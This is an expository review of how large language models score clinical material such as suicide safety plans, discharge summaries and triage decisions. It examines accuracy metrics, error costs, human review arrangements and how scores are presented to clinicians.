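# Language-model scoring in safety-critical clinical care: presenting scores, contesting them, and who answers for them

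## What is scored, who sees the score and what it can do

Language-model scoring in clinical care means using a large language model (LLM), a program that generates text from statistical patterns in very large collections of writing, to grade clinical material. The material may be a clinician's note, a conversation, a description of a patient's condition, or a text from another AI system. The resulting LLM score is a number, a grade or a colour. Interest in the method comes mostly from the difficulty of relying on expert reviewers, who need training and time and still disagree with one another. In suicide prevention or emergency medicine a wrong score can contribute to serious harm, so proposals for LLM scoring usually keep a clinician in charge. How much harm that clinician can prevent depends on what the score describes, who receives it and what follows from it.

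### How a model produces a score

Developers give a model a prompt (its instructions and material) containing the text to be scored and a rubric, meaning the written criteria for each score. They ask for a score, often with a written reason. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes common additions to this design, including graded examples in the prompt, clinical guidelines for the model to check against, further training, and several models voting on one score.

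One example is the automated rating of suicide safety plans, which are short written lists that a patient and a clinician draw up together for the patient to use if suicidal thoughts return. Stanley and Brown (2012) set out the method in *Safety Planning Intervention*. It takes about 20 to 45 minutes and works best after a full assessment of the patient's risk. The patient first learns to recognise the warning signs of a crisis, then tries distracting activities alone, then seeks out people or places that offer distraction. If that fails, the patient tells a friend or relative about the crisis, and after that contacts professionals. In the sixth step, the patient and clinician agree in advance how to make the patient's surroundings safer. Some forms add reasons for living as a seventh step. A patient who feels in immediate danger should skip the sequence and go straight to emergency care.

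Stanley and Brown contrast the plan with the older "no-suicide contract", in which a patient promises not to attempt suicide but gets little guidance on what to do in a crisis. The plan's value therefore depends on its content. They argue that a specific warning sign is more likely than a vague one to prompt the patient to use the plan.

There is limited evidence that better-written plans lead to better outcomes. In *Assessing variability and implementation fidelity of suicide prevention safety planning*, Gamarra, Luciano and colleagues (2015) coded the plans of 180 veterans in Boston whom clinicians had flagged as at high risk. Each extra point in total quality score (0 to 21) was associated with about 12% lower odds of psychiatric hospitalisation in the following year. The researchers found no statistically significant link with suicide attempts. According to the Suicide Prevention Resource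 Center's *Safety Planning*, they also cautioned that the patients with better plans may have differed from the others to begin with.

The quality of safety plans varies, though. *National implementation of advanced training in the safety planning intervention* (Brown, Batdorf and colleagues, 2025) describes the advanced training programme that the US Department of Veterans Affairs introduced in response. Individual feedback is harder to provide, because someone with training has to read every plan.

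Donnelly, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Safety Plan Scoring in Outpatient Mental Health Settings*, built the Safety Plan Fidelity Rater to do that reading. (Gregory Brown, who devised the intervention with Barbara Stanley, is one of the authors.) They worked with 266 typed plans from 61 clinics in New York State, after the removal of identifying details. Software extracted the text, divided it into steps and split each step into single entries. A model then received one entry at a time with the rubric for that step. For warning signs, the rubric has four levels:

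| Score | What the entry contains |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | Nothing, or a note that does not clearly show that the clinician tried to get an answer |
| 1 | Something irrelevant, a vague thought, an unexplained emotion or an unclear situation |
| 2 | Some personal detail, but too little for a full picture |
| 3 | Specific thoughts, detailed feelings or intense symptoms |

"Not sleeping well" scores 2. Under the rubric, an entry that combines two elements worth 2 each scores 3, but an entry that combines two elements worth 1 each still scores 1. If a patient lists more than the three warning signs the form allows for, only the three highest scores count.

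Donnelly and colleagues also tried two shorter scales to see whether the models would do better with fewer levels. Merging the old 2 with the old 3 puts "not sleeping well" in the top category, while merging the old 2 with the old 1 puts the same words in the lowest category above zero. Whether this entry counts as poor work therefore depends on which levels the designers merge. Donnelly and colleagues say that research on patient outcomes should come before any change to the original scale.

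A clinician who respects a refusal and records it briefly can also get the same score of 0 as one who never asked. The rubric gives "Client declined to answer" as an example of an entry worth 0, because it does not clearly show an attempt by the clinician. But Stanley and Brown tell clinicians that patients can skip a step they cannot or do not want to use.

The researchers added a written reason so that clinicians would get feedback they could interpret, and their prompt places it after the score. An LLM generates text in sequence, so a model that follows this format without reasoning first has already produced the score when it starts on the reason. The reason is therefore a justification written afterwards and cannot have shaped the score. (One of the three models in the study, o3-mini, does generate intermediate reasoning before it answers.) A clinician can still test such a reason against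 the plan, but it is weak evidence of how the model arrived at the score.

### A low score means different things

In the safety plan example, the LLM scores a clinician's work, and a low score marks the work as poor. Researchers have also used LLMs to score other records of care. *Automating the quality monitoring of a hospital discharge summary improvement project* used LLMs to reproduce clinicians' quality ratings of discharge summaries, the documents hospitals send out when a patient leaves. In *Large language model evaluation and feedback of transcribed simulated physician-patient verbal interactions*, Nolan and Burke (2026) had models assess medical students' practice interviews against 55 items on history-taking and 19 on how the student presented the diagnosis and plan. *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026) reviews an experiment in which models rated 859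 text-based counselling sessions for the strength of the relationship between counsellor and client.

A false low is a score lower than trained human raters would give, and a false high is a score higher than they would give. A false low on a safety plan first harms the clinician, who receives undeserved criticism and may spend the patient's time rewriting an entry the patient already understands. A false high does more harm to the patient, who goes home with a vague plan that nobody has a reason to improve.

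When an LLM scores a patient's urgency or risk, the dangerous error is a score that is too low, because it marks the patient as less urgent than they are. Emergency staff call this undertriage. *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage*, a retrospective evaluation, explains that undertriage risks delaying recognition of a life-threatening illness, while overtriage diverts staff and beds to patients who need them less and adds to crowding. A score that is too high therefore harms the other patients in the queue. A designer who wants a cautious system must make it err towards high scores for triage and towards low scores for safety plans.

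The Emergency Severity Index, a triage scale that many hospitals use, runs from level 1, the most urgent, to level 5, the least urgent. A low score here means that a patient is marked as less urgent, which is a high number on that scale, so readers can misread the numbers.

LLMs also score the output of other AI systems, which researchers call LLM-as-a-judge. A low score marks the output as unreliable. Genovese and colleagues describe a judge that grades AI-written summaries of patient records on nine attributes, including accuracy, thoroughness and organisation. If the judge scores a wrong summary too high, the summary can reach a clinician who relies on it. Scoring a sound summary too low usually does less harm, because someone discards or rechecks it, but the delay matters if the summary was needed quickly.

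A low score for AI output needs interpretation even when it is correct. VeriFact, a system by Chung and colleagues that Genovese and colleagues review, breaks a hospital narrative into separate statements and checks each against the patient's record. It can label a true statement "Not Supported" because the fact never entered the record, though a doctor who was at the bedside may know it.

Even within a single system, readers can confuse what is being scored. The safety plan rubric measures how well an entry is written, but its description of a 2 refers to detail for assessing suicide risk, and in the sample outputs that Donnelly and colleagues print, GPT-4's reason for a 3 focuses on the severity of the patient's symptoms. A hurried reader could take that 3 as a warning about the patient, or a 1 as reassurance. Both readings would be wrong, because a patient at any level of risk can have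 an excellent or a poor plan.

### Who receives the score, and where the human stands

Donnelly and colleagues imagine their rater inside the electronic health record, with feedback appearing while the clinician writes the plan. The score would go to that clinician and only prompt a second look. The same score could also go to a supervisor who decides on further training, or to a dashboard that compares clinics. A triage score can change the order in which doctors see patients, and a score for AI output can determine whether software releases a draft or holds it back. The model's task is the same in each case, but the consequences of an error differ greatly, and the person best placed to notice the error may not see the score.

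People often say all such arrangements have a "human in the loop", but the term properly means that a person must or may check the output before it takes effect. It helps to ask at what point in the process the person can do this.

A reviewer may approve every score before it has any effect. For safety plans, a supervisor would read each plan alongside its score before releasing the feedback. In theory this gives the most protection, but the supervisor has to do much of the reading that the tool was supposed to save.

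Checking only exceptions takes less work. The hospital sets a limit, such as a score of 0 or 1, and the software sends only entries with those scores to a reviewer. The limit determines which errors the reviewer can find. With this limit, the reviewer could find entries the model scored too low, but would never see a vague entry that the model scored 3.

In an audit, a quality team samples last month's scores, compares them with the plans and looks for patterns. An audit can lead to a better rubric or the withdrawal of the tool, but it comes too late for a patient who has already gone home with a weak plan, so an audit alone does not put a human in the loop.

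In any of these positions, the check counts as clinician review only if the reviewer compares the score with the underlying record. Reading the score and the model's own reason for it is not enough, because the model produced both. In the pop-up design, the clinician who receives the score is also the only check on it, and is being graded at the same time.

### What a clinician can do about a score, and who answers for it

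Several terms in this area have different meanings, though they sound interchangeable. Suppose the model scores a warning sign as 1, and the clinician who wrote the plan with the patient thinks it should be a 2.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explanation | An account of why the entry received its score | The model adds that the entry names an emotion without any detail. |
| Override | Acting against a score without changing it | The clinician keeps the patient's wording, and the 1 stays on file. |
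| Contest | Challenging a score, with reasons and evidence, before someone who can change it or its consequences | The clinician shows a supervisor the session notes and asks for a correction. |
| Appeal | Asking a further person or body to reconsider the result of a contest | The supervisor refuses, and the clinician goes to a review panel. |
| Responsibility | Having a task to carry out | A quality lead has the job of checking disputed scores each week. |
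| Accountability | The duty to explain and answer for a score or decision, and to bear the consequences | The quality lead must tell the hospital's board why errors went uncorrected. |
| Legal liability | An obligation that a court can enforce | A court orders the hospital to compensate a patient for negligent care. |

Override is the easiest of these to provide, and hospitals can mistake it for the others. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a randomised trial in working clinics, an LLM reviewed consultations and raised a red alert for serious concerns. Clinicians could follow its advice fully, partly or not at all, and an expert panel later judged whether each decision to follow or decline the advice was justified. Clinicians who declined could treat the patient as they thought best, but declining an alert does not correct it.

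When a score is about a patient, overriding it may be all that matters in the moment, but an override settles much less when the score is about a clinician's work, because a score of 1 on file can still count towards a clinic's average or an appraisal months later. The clinician then needs a way to contest the score. Contestability, an idea older than LLMs, is the property of a system and its procedures that makes an effective contest possible. An explanation helps the clinician prepare a challenge, but it does not give anyone the power to act on one.

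A hospital may also make a nurse responsible for checking scores and hold her accountable for errors without giving her the time or authority to change the scores. Legal liability follows separate rules and may fall on someone who never saw the score.

### What is in use in 2026

Scoring of clinicians' documents has gone furthest into routine practice. NYU Langone Health, a hospital system in New York, reported in 2024 that it had used AI since 2021 to grade doctors' notes and that it tracked the results on dashboards. The criteria include completeness, conciseness and correctness. The system's description refers to machine learning in general, so it doesn't establish that LLMs have done the scoring since 2021. Clinicians in the primary-care trial did see an LLM's alerts during real consultations, but under trial conditions rather than in routine use.

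The safety plan rater is still experimental, as its developers acknowledge. It covers four of the seven steps, because removing names and telephone numbers left too little text in the steps that list contacts. Its agreement with trained raters varies by step. Genovese and colleagues conclude that LLM judges can support the evaluation of AI output in controlled settings but should not replace human reviewers.

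Most published work on scoring patients is at an earlier stage. *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings* (Thomas, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compared automated ratings of suicide risk with those of human experts. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, a study of 39,375 patients at a university hospital, tested several models on past visits, so a wrong score could not delay anyone's care. In October 2026, *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Emergency Triage Using Synthetic Clinical Dialogues* (Albalawi, Alotaibi and colleagues, 2026) was still testing triage on invented conversations.

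## Testing whether a low score is accurate enough to act on

Researchers test an LLM's scores by comparing them with trained people's scores for the same material, and usually summarize the comparison in one figure. For the Safety Plan Fidelity Rater, the experimental tool for rating suicide safety plans, the best figure for warning signs is 79 out of 100. But a clinician whose entry received a 1 needs to know how often the tool is right when it gives a 1, which is 45% of the time according to the published counts.

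### From a table of counts to a single figure

In *Automated Safety Plan Scoring in Outpatient Mental Health Settings*, Donnelly and colleagues tested GPT-4, LLaMA 3 and o3-mini on their 266 plans. They ran each model with three scoring scales and three technical settings, for a total of 27 combinations for every step of the plan. On the original four-level scale, the best combination for warning signs reached 52. The 79 came from LLaMA 3 on the shorter scale, which merges the old 2 and 3 into a top score of 2.

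These are the counts behind the 79:

| | Model gave 0 | Model gave 1 | Model gave 2 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coders gave 0 | 19 | 11 | 5 | 35 |
| Coders gave 1 | 0 | 121 | 17 | 138 |
| Coders gave 2 | 6 | 138 | 455 | 599 |
| Total | 25 | 270 | 477 | 772 |

The cells with 19, 121 and 455 show where the model and the coders agreed. In each row, the numbers to the left of that cell are false lows and the numbers to the right are false highs.

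The model gave 270 entries a 1, and the coders agreed on 121 of them, so the precision of a 1 is 45%. The coders gave 138 entries a 1, including those 121, so recall is 88%. A supervisor looking for weak entries might be content with that recall, but the clinician who receives the score cares about precision.

The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 falls sharply if either precision or recall is low. It is 0.63 for a score of 0, 0.59 for a 1 and 0.85 for a 2. Weighted F1 averages these values according to how many entries the coders put at each level. The coders gave 599 of the 772 entries a 2, so that score carries 78% of the weight, and the weighted F1 of 0.79 mostly reflects how well the model recognises good entries. The unweighted average is 0.69.

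Simple accuracy is even less informative. The model agreed with the coders on 77.1% of entries, while a program that gave every entry a 2 without reading it would have agreed on 77.6%. (That program would do worse on weighted F1, with 68, because it would never find a weak entry.)

Chance-corrected agreement deals with this problem by subtracting the agreement that two raters would reach by luck. The best-known version is Cohen's kappa:

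kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the model had assigned the same number of 0s, 1s and 2s at random, it would have agreed with the coders 54.3% of the time. It actually agreed with them 77.1% of the time, so kappa is (0.771 − 0.543) / (1 − 0.543), or 0.50, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. A weighted kappa treats a one-point disagreement as less serious than a two-point disagreement.

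Li and colleagues reviewed 134 studies of LLM judges and report that researchers commonly use kappa or the related intraclass correlation for graded categories, and ordinary correlation for continuous scores. Correlation can mislead because a model that always scores one point too low can still correlate perfectly with human raters.

### What the safety plan rater's low scores are worth

The model gave 295 warning signs a 0 or a 1. The coders had rated 144 of those (49%) higher, all with the top score. A clinician who received a low score was therefore about as likely to have written a good entry as a poor one. On this step alone, there was roughly one wrongly low score for every two of the 266 plans.

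The 0s were more reliable than the 1s. Coders disagreed with 6 of the 25 scores of 0, a precision of 76% (the paper reports 79%). With so few cases, the true share of false lows among the 0s could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 43%.

The model gave falsely high scores less often than falsely low ones. It gave the top score to 22 (13%) of the 173 entries that coders rated 0 or 1. For safety plans, erring toward low scores is more cautious.

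The share of low scores that are false also rises as clinicians write better plans, if the model's error rates stay the same. Coders currently consider 22% of the warning signs weak. If better training halved that to 11%, about 69% of the model's low scores would be false.

The paper doesn't report how often the coders agreed with one another, so it is hard to say how much of this is due to the model. Some of the 144 false lows are borderline cases if trained coders often disagree over whether an entry deserves a 1 or a 2, but they are model errors if coders nearly always agree. The paper also doesn't describe holding back a separate set of plans for a final test, so picking the best of 27 combinations may have made the result look better than it is. Donnelly and colleagues call the work "too premature to apply different scoring systems practically" and want more research on which model and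 scale to use.

Weighted F1 can also be misleading when comparing steps. The best combination for the step on making the environment safe, which covers access to things like firearms or stored medication, uses o3-mini. It has a lower weighted F1 than the best combination for warning signs, but its low scores are more reliable.

| Step | Weighted F1 | Agreement with coders | Agreement from always giving the commonest score | Kappa | Low scores that coders rated higher |
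| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warning signs | 79 | 77% | 78% | 0.50 | 144 of 295 (49%) |
| Making the environment safe | 77 | 76% | 61% | 0.57 | 43 of 139 (31%) |
| Reasons for living | 92 | 92% | 85% | 0.70 | 13 of 45 (29%) |

The kappas and the shares in the last column come from the published counts. The counts for coping strategies do not add up exactly, so that step is missing. For the environment step, only a 0 counts as low, because that step's best scale merges the old 1 and 2, so a 1 can describe an entry with some useful detail. The model also scored 20 of the 116 entries as 1 when coders had scored them 0, so it treated about one in six essentially empty entries as if they contained a plan. Coders agreed with only 12 of the model's 27 scores of 1 for reasons for living, even though the overall figure there is excellent.

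### When all the scores run low, or high

A model can put work in roughly the right order and still mark all of it too severely. *Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?* (Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues, 2026) found this with public hospital cases in South Africa. Panels of two specialists worked through 300 cases, recorded their own diagnoses and then used a 1-to-5 scale to score 330 diagnoses made by AI systems and ward doctors. A "jury" of three models (Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3) scored the same diagnoses against the panels' answers. On average, the jury scored the main diagnosis 0.9 points lower than the panels did, and the list of alternative diagnoses 1.3 points lower.

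Such an offset matters once someone sets a cutoff. If a hospital reviews every diagnosis that scores 2 or less, and the jury scores a point lower than specialists do, reviewers will also get many diagnoses that specialists would have given a 3.

The researchers recalibrated the jury's scores with isotonic regression to correct the offset. This method uses pairs of jury and panel scores to estimate which panel score each jury score tends to correspond to, without ever placing a higher jury score below a lower one. On cases left out of the fitting, the correction removed the average gap and reduced the typical error on patient safety from 1.7 points to 1.3. But it could do little about the order of the diagnoses, because it moves whole groups of scores up or down together. The jury's rank correlation with the panels on patient safety was 0.52 before the correction and 0.51 after.

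Recalibrating the safety plan rater by hand would have the same limitation. The 270 warning signs that LLaMA 3 scored 1 had an average coder score of 1.47, so a recalibrated tool would report about 1.5 for every one of them. That is correct on average, but it would not help a clinician tell whether her entry is among the 121 that deserved a 1 or the 138 that deserved a 2.

Any correction also has to come from local human scores for the same kind of document and the same criterion. In *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026) compared six openly available models with experts on German hospital texts. The judge they examined most closely for graded scores tended to score too high, unlike the South African jury. It overrated the succinctness of report summaries by 1.3 points on a five-point scale but underrated the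 thoroughness of nursing summaries by about one point. On usefulness, it scored the report summaries too high and the nursing summaries too low.

This judge gave a different score from the expert panel in 57% of decisions. Yet the overall chance-corrected agreement between models and experts on the same kinds of text ranged from 0.62 to 0.87, which many readers would call good. The two findings are compatible because the agreement measure penalizes one-point differences only slightly. That may be reasonable for tracking an average over time, but one point can decide whether an entry falls below a limit.

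Pakull and colleagues also report that the judges' scores differed most from the experts' on items where the experts were unanimous, and warn that clinicians would defer to a judge most readily on these items. That finding depends partly on their measure, which compares a judge's score with the whole spread of expert scores and so penalises a deviation more heavily when all the experts chose the same score. On the simpler measure of distance from the experts' median, the judges did slightly better where the experts agreed more.

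### Dangerous misses

An LLM that scores urgency can have high overall accuracy and still miss an unacceptable number of emergencies. Suppose 1,000 patients arrive and 50 of them need immediate care. A model that tells 10 of those 50 to wait, and makes no other mistake, is 99% accurate, but it has undertriaged one in five of the patients who need immediate care. A triage study should therefore report undertriage separately for the most urgent patients (100% minus the recall for that group). It should also report the size of the errors, because sending a patient with a heart attack to the back of the queue is much worse than placing a patient one level too low.

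Rouillard and colleagues applied this kind of test to diagnoses. They counted a severe error whenever the specialists considered a diagnosis a serious risk to the patient and another rater scored its safety at least three points higher than the specialists did. The jury made this error on 4.2% of the risky diagnoses, compared with 16.7% for second panels of human specialists. But the second panels re-scored only 30 diagnoses, and only some of those were risky, so one or two cases could change their error rate considerably.

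In one of the jury's errors, the specialists had rated the risk as high because doctors manage a stroke differently in a young patient. The jury's prompt did not include the patient's age, so improving the model would not have fixed the error. In another, the specialists had made the mistake, marking a diagnosis down for omitting tuberculosis when it was listed. Combining three models did not help much, because they tended to make the same mistakes. The jury's error rate lay between those of its best member (3.2%) and its worst (7.4%).

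Misses were more frequent in the German audit, where models searched letters to cancer patients for errors that could cause harm. The best combination of model and prompt missed 10% of the errors that experts had marked as major or critical, with a plausible range of 5% to 18%, while the worst missed 87%. The best combination also raised many false alarms.

### Why some results look much better

*Automating the quality monitoring of a hospital discharge summary improvement project* reports some of the strongest results in this area. The researchers trained Llama 4 on summaries that clinicians at Salford Royal Hospital in England had already graded, and asked it only whether a section was "perfect". The safety plan rater had no such training and worked from written instructions. For the section that tells the family doctor what to do next, the Salford model had an F1 of 95% for finding perfect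 sections. Its low scores were also accurate. It caught 90% of the sections that clinicians had marked down, and the published rates imply that only about one in ten of its "not perfect" labels went to a section that clinicians had graded perfect.

For the section on medication changes, however, the F1 was 87%. Clinicians had rated 90% of these sections perfect, so a program that called all of them perfect would score 95%. The accuracy, sensitivity and specificity reported for this section are also consistent with one another only if about 51% of the test cases were perfect, yet the researchers say they left the test set unchanged. Until someone explains this discrepancy, a hospital has no good basis for acting on a low score for medication changes. More than twenty clinicians did the original grading, and the study doesn't measure how far they agreed.

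The Salford team wanted to follow monthly trends, and they argue that the model need not be perfect for that. Clinicians had graded about 47 summaries a month. When the model graded 1,000 a month, an apparent dip in quality at the end of 2019 disappeared, which suggests that the small samples had produced it by chance. The argument holds as long as the model's errors stay constant. If the hospital introduces a new template and the model wrongly gives its wording lower scores, the chart will show a decline that never happened, so the researchers recommend regular manual checks.

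Schaye, DiTullio and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model–Based Assessment of Clinical Reasoning Documentation*, measured how closely human raters agreed when scoring admission notes by junior doctors at two US medical centres. The raters' scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.77 to 0.84, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The study's language models, smaller ones that classify text without generating it, performed worst on low and middle scores. One model was meant to identify notes with the lowest score for explaining the doctor's reasoning. Given one such note and one better note, it would rank them correctly 83% of the time. But only about 10% of the notes had that lowest score, and the model's precision, averaged over possible cut-offs, was 0.36. The researchers abandoned separate models for the lower scores and only distinguished top-scoring explanations from all others.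 A doctor who gets the lower result therefore can't tell from it whether the explanation was thin or missing.

Performance in ranking pairs of notes by their explanations also dropped, from 85% at New York University to 75% at the second site, the University of Cincinnati, which used a different language model. In Cincinnati, an older system built on word recognition and fixed rules scored the list of possible diagnoses better than the language model did.

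The highest agreement comes from the least realistic material. Kamaleddin, Mirjalili and colleagues (2026), in *Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Psychotherapy Fidelity Assessment*, report agreement of 0.96 and 0.93 with the consensus of 16 human raters for two kinds of therapy, using ten selected sessions for each. Individual raters agreed with one another less well (0.87 and 0.77), but a consensus of 16 people varies less than one person's ratings. In the study's simulated sessions, software played both parts, and prompts made the "therapist" a novice, an intermediate or an expert. Distinguishing an obvious novice from an obvious expert is easier than distinguishing two ordinary trainees, and wide differences between sessions also raise this measure of agreement. Thirteen of the 16 raters came from an online recruitment service. Kamaleddin and colleagues call the work a proof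 of concept and recommend studies with human trainees.

Most of the wider literature can't settle whether a low score is safe to act on. Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*, examined 49 studies of LLMs that grade other AI systems. Thirteen used no human experts at all, and among the rest the median number was three. They also describe a problem that agreement figures can't reveal. A judge from the same family as the system it grades may lack the same medical knowledge, and then the two will agree on an answer that is wrong. (Rouillard and colleagues looked for a related problem, models favouring diagnoses from their own company, and found no evidence of it.)

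For difficult clinical reasoning, disagreement among clinicians limits what any test can show. Li, Akhtar and colleagues cite one benchmark where an LLM jury's agreement with clinicians was 0.47 and the clinicians' agreement with one another was 0.43. A model can hardly do better than that when the clinicians' ratings are the standard. But the same figures mean that a single clinician's low score would also be a poor basis for a serious decision.

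### Repeat runs and subgroups

An LLM can score the same text differently on different occasions. Donnelly and colleagues describe LLaMA 3 as the most consistent of their three models, meaning that its weighted F1 hardly changed when they altered a technical setting. Individual entries may still have changed scores, because two runs can have the same weighted F1 with errors on different entries.

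To test repeatability properly, researchers have to score the same item repeatedly with nothing changed. Rouillard and colleagues did so 30 times for each of three cases. The standard deviation of the safety scores was only 0.10 with o3 but above 0.4 with the other two models. A model that gives a 3 half the time and a 4 the other half has a standard deviation of 0.5. Pakull and colleagues ran each of their judges three times. When the judges had to say whether a text contained an error, their runs disagreed on average 6.5% to 10.3% of the time, depending on the model. When a score is close to the threshold for a warning, chance alone can therefore decide whether a clinician receives one. Averaging the scores from several runs reduces this problem but costs more. A hospital also has to repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model.

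Subgroup checks test whether errors fall more heavily on some people than on others. Only one of the 49 studies in the MedJUDGE review tested for demographic bias. Donnelly and colleagues could not have tested for it because they had no demographic data on the patients. There are reasons to expect differences. Rouillard and colleagues cite an evaluation in Rwanda in which LLM judges did markedly worse with text in Kinyarwanda and missed demographic biases that local doctors spotted. In a safety plan, a patient with limited English may describe a warning sign in few words. A rubric that rewards detail could then penalise both the patient and the clinician who wrote those words down faithfully.

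Such checks need a lot of human scoring. To estimate a share of false lows near one half to within five percentage points, a hospital needs trained raters to check about 385 low scores, and as many again for each subgroup it wants to examine. The number rises further when the sample includes several entries from the same plan, because those entries resemble one another.

### A ladder of uses

Whether an error rate is acceptable depends on how the score will be used. Schaye and colleagues accept an F1 above 0.70 for feedback that helps trainees learn, but say that high-stakes assessment would need a higher standard. Li, Akhtar and colleagues divide applications into three tiers of risk. They place quality checks on clinical documents in the middle tier, where a human must verify the output, and triage support in the top tier. Their numerical pass marks, such as less than 5% variation when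 only the order or format of the material changes, are proposals that still need testing in clinical work.

The table arranges four uses of a low score by how much harm an error can do.

| Use | What a wrong score can do | Evidence to have first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Private feedback to the clinician | Waste time, or lead the clinician to spoil a good entry | Precision of each low score on local documents, which the clinicians should know |
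| Selecting cases for review | Waste reviewers' time, or leave weak work unread | Recall for weak work, from a human-scored sample that includes high scores; repeat runs near the limit |
| Blocking an action or changing a patient's place in the queue | Delay care, or let a dangerous error through | A trial in the live service; rates of missed danger and false alarm with their uncertainty; repeat runs; results by patient group |
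| Discipline or pay | Cost a clinician income or reputation | Measured agreement between human raters; many cases per clinician; stable scores over time; results by patient group and by clinician group; a demonstrated link between the score and good care |

The safety plan rater's precision on warning signs is poor, but perhaps not too poor for private feedback. About half of its low scores would be wrong, but a clinician can reread a warning sign in seconds. A clinic could reasonably try such feedback in a small study, provided the clinicians knew how often the low scores were wrong. Otherwise, some would rewrite good entries, and others would soon stop reading the feedback.

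The tool looks better for selecting cases to review. Reviewers who read only the 295 warning signs with low scores would read 38% of the total and find 87% of the weak ones. A false low score would then waste a minute of a reviewer's time, provided the reviewer recognises it as false. Rouillard and colleagues offer some support for this use. They had the jury compare AI diagnoses with the ward's, and the lower the jury's safety score, the more often specialists later disagreed with the ward. Pakull and colleagues also think current judges can flag texts for clinicians, but they rule out unsupervised use.

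Using a low score to block an action requires evidence from the live service, because a test on old records can't show what happens when staff are busy or patients wait longer. Triage needs the same evidence even if the software only suggests a level, since patients may start waiting before anyone has examined the suggestion. A 10% miss rate for serious errors is too high for a safeguard that works alone, but it might be acceptable for an additional check if people kept looking as carefully as they did before the software was introduced.

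Scores used to decide discipline or pay need to be the most accurate, and none of these studies tested a score for that purpose. The safety plan study had about four plans per clinic, far too few to compare clinics, let alone individual clinicians. Collecting more plans would average out random errors, but it wouldn't help a clinician whose terse style makes the model score good entries too low, because the same error would recur in every plan she wrote.

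## Showing a score to a clinician

Knowing that about half of a tool's low scores are false helps a clinician only if the screen gives her a way to check the score it shows. The screen's designers decide how much detail to show, what to put next to the score and when to reveal it. Most experiments on these decisions have used diagnoses or risk estimates, so their results apply to scores for clinicians' documents only by analogy.

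### Number, band or colour

A number keeps the most detail and is easy to compare with human ratings later, but it can look more exact than it is. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents written reports of 15 invented breast-imaging cases. Each report included an "AI estimated malignancy risk" as a percentage, with a sentence interpreting it. For half of the readings, the researchers replaced the sound percentage with one that was off by 33 to 80 points. Residents in their first three years chose the right management 77.3% of the time with a sound percentage and 45.3% with a wrong one. More senior residents did almost as well with a wrong percentage (89.3%) as with a sound one (90.7%). Every resident saw a percentage, so the study can't show whether a band would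 have misled the junior residents less.

Bands match the decisions staff have to make, such as "see now" or "can wait". But two patients a single point apart can land in different bands, and the clinician can't see how close they were. A wrong band can also mislead experienced clinicians. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists saw suggested categories that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust the rest. When the suggested category was wrong, the share of mammograms that very experienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Among inexperienced radiologists, it fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

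Of the ways to show a score, colour is the quickest to take in but also the easiest to misread. A clinician could take red next to a safety plan as a warning about the patient, when it only means that the plan's wording is vague. In an experiment on respiratory failure, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, 2025) put scores from 0 to 100 on a coloured bar labelled "unlikely" at one end and "likely" at the other. They also adjusted the scores so that 50 was the dividing line for every diagnosis. Labels like these give a colour a fixed meaning and help readers who can't tell red from green.

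### Item scores or a total

A total score is quick to read and easy to chart over time. Gamarra and colleagues used a total score when they found a link between better safety plans and fewer hospitalisations, though human coders did the scoring.

A total score hides where a plan is weak, and for the Safety Plan Fidelity Rater it would also combine scales with different standards. With the best-performing scale for each step, a plan could earn up to 6 points for warning signs, 6 for coping strategies, 4 for making the environment safe and 2 for reasons for living, or 18 altogether. A "somewhat specific" warning sign earns full marks on its scale, while a "somewhat specific" plan for the environment earns half marks on its scale. A plan with full marks everywhere else and nothing about the environment would still score 14 out of 18, even though that omission is dangerous if the patient keeps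 a gun at home.

Item scores would show the clinician the gap, but they would also expose more of the model's mistakes, because each entry is another chance for a falsely low score. LLaMA 3 gave falsely low scores to 19% of the warning signs. If such errors were independent, nearly half of all plans with three warning signs would have at least one error. Item scores therefore work only if the clinician can quickly check them and dismiss the wrong ones.

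### The written reason

A reason written after the score, like the safety plan rater's, can't have shaped the score and may cite a feature that had no effect on it. Asking for the reason first lets it influence the score, but so can things the reason doesn't mention. For example, LLM judges are known to react to the length of a text and the order of the material. A developer can test a reason by changing the text and scoring it again. If the stated reason for a score of 1 is that the text lacks detail, adding the detail should raise the score, and adding empty words should not.

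A reason is still useful because a clinician can check it against the rubric. In one sample output in *Automated Safety Plan Scoring in Outpatient Mental Health Settings*, o3-mini scored "excessive sleeping, hearing voices" a 3, and the reason given was that the criteria explicitly mention both. The criteria list "hearing voices", but the closest match for "excessive sleeping" is "excessive sleep disturbance". The error did not matter here because the score matches the human rater's, but a clinician with the rubric next to the reason could find it quickly.

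Early evidence on whether explanations help clinicians reject wrong AI output was discouraging. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes two studies. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, published in *JAMA* in 2023, biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. In a study by Umerenkov and colleagues, an LLM's explanations made physicians agree with its diagnoses more often, although the explanations contained errors.

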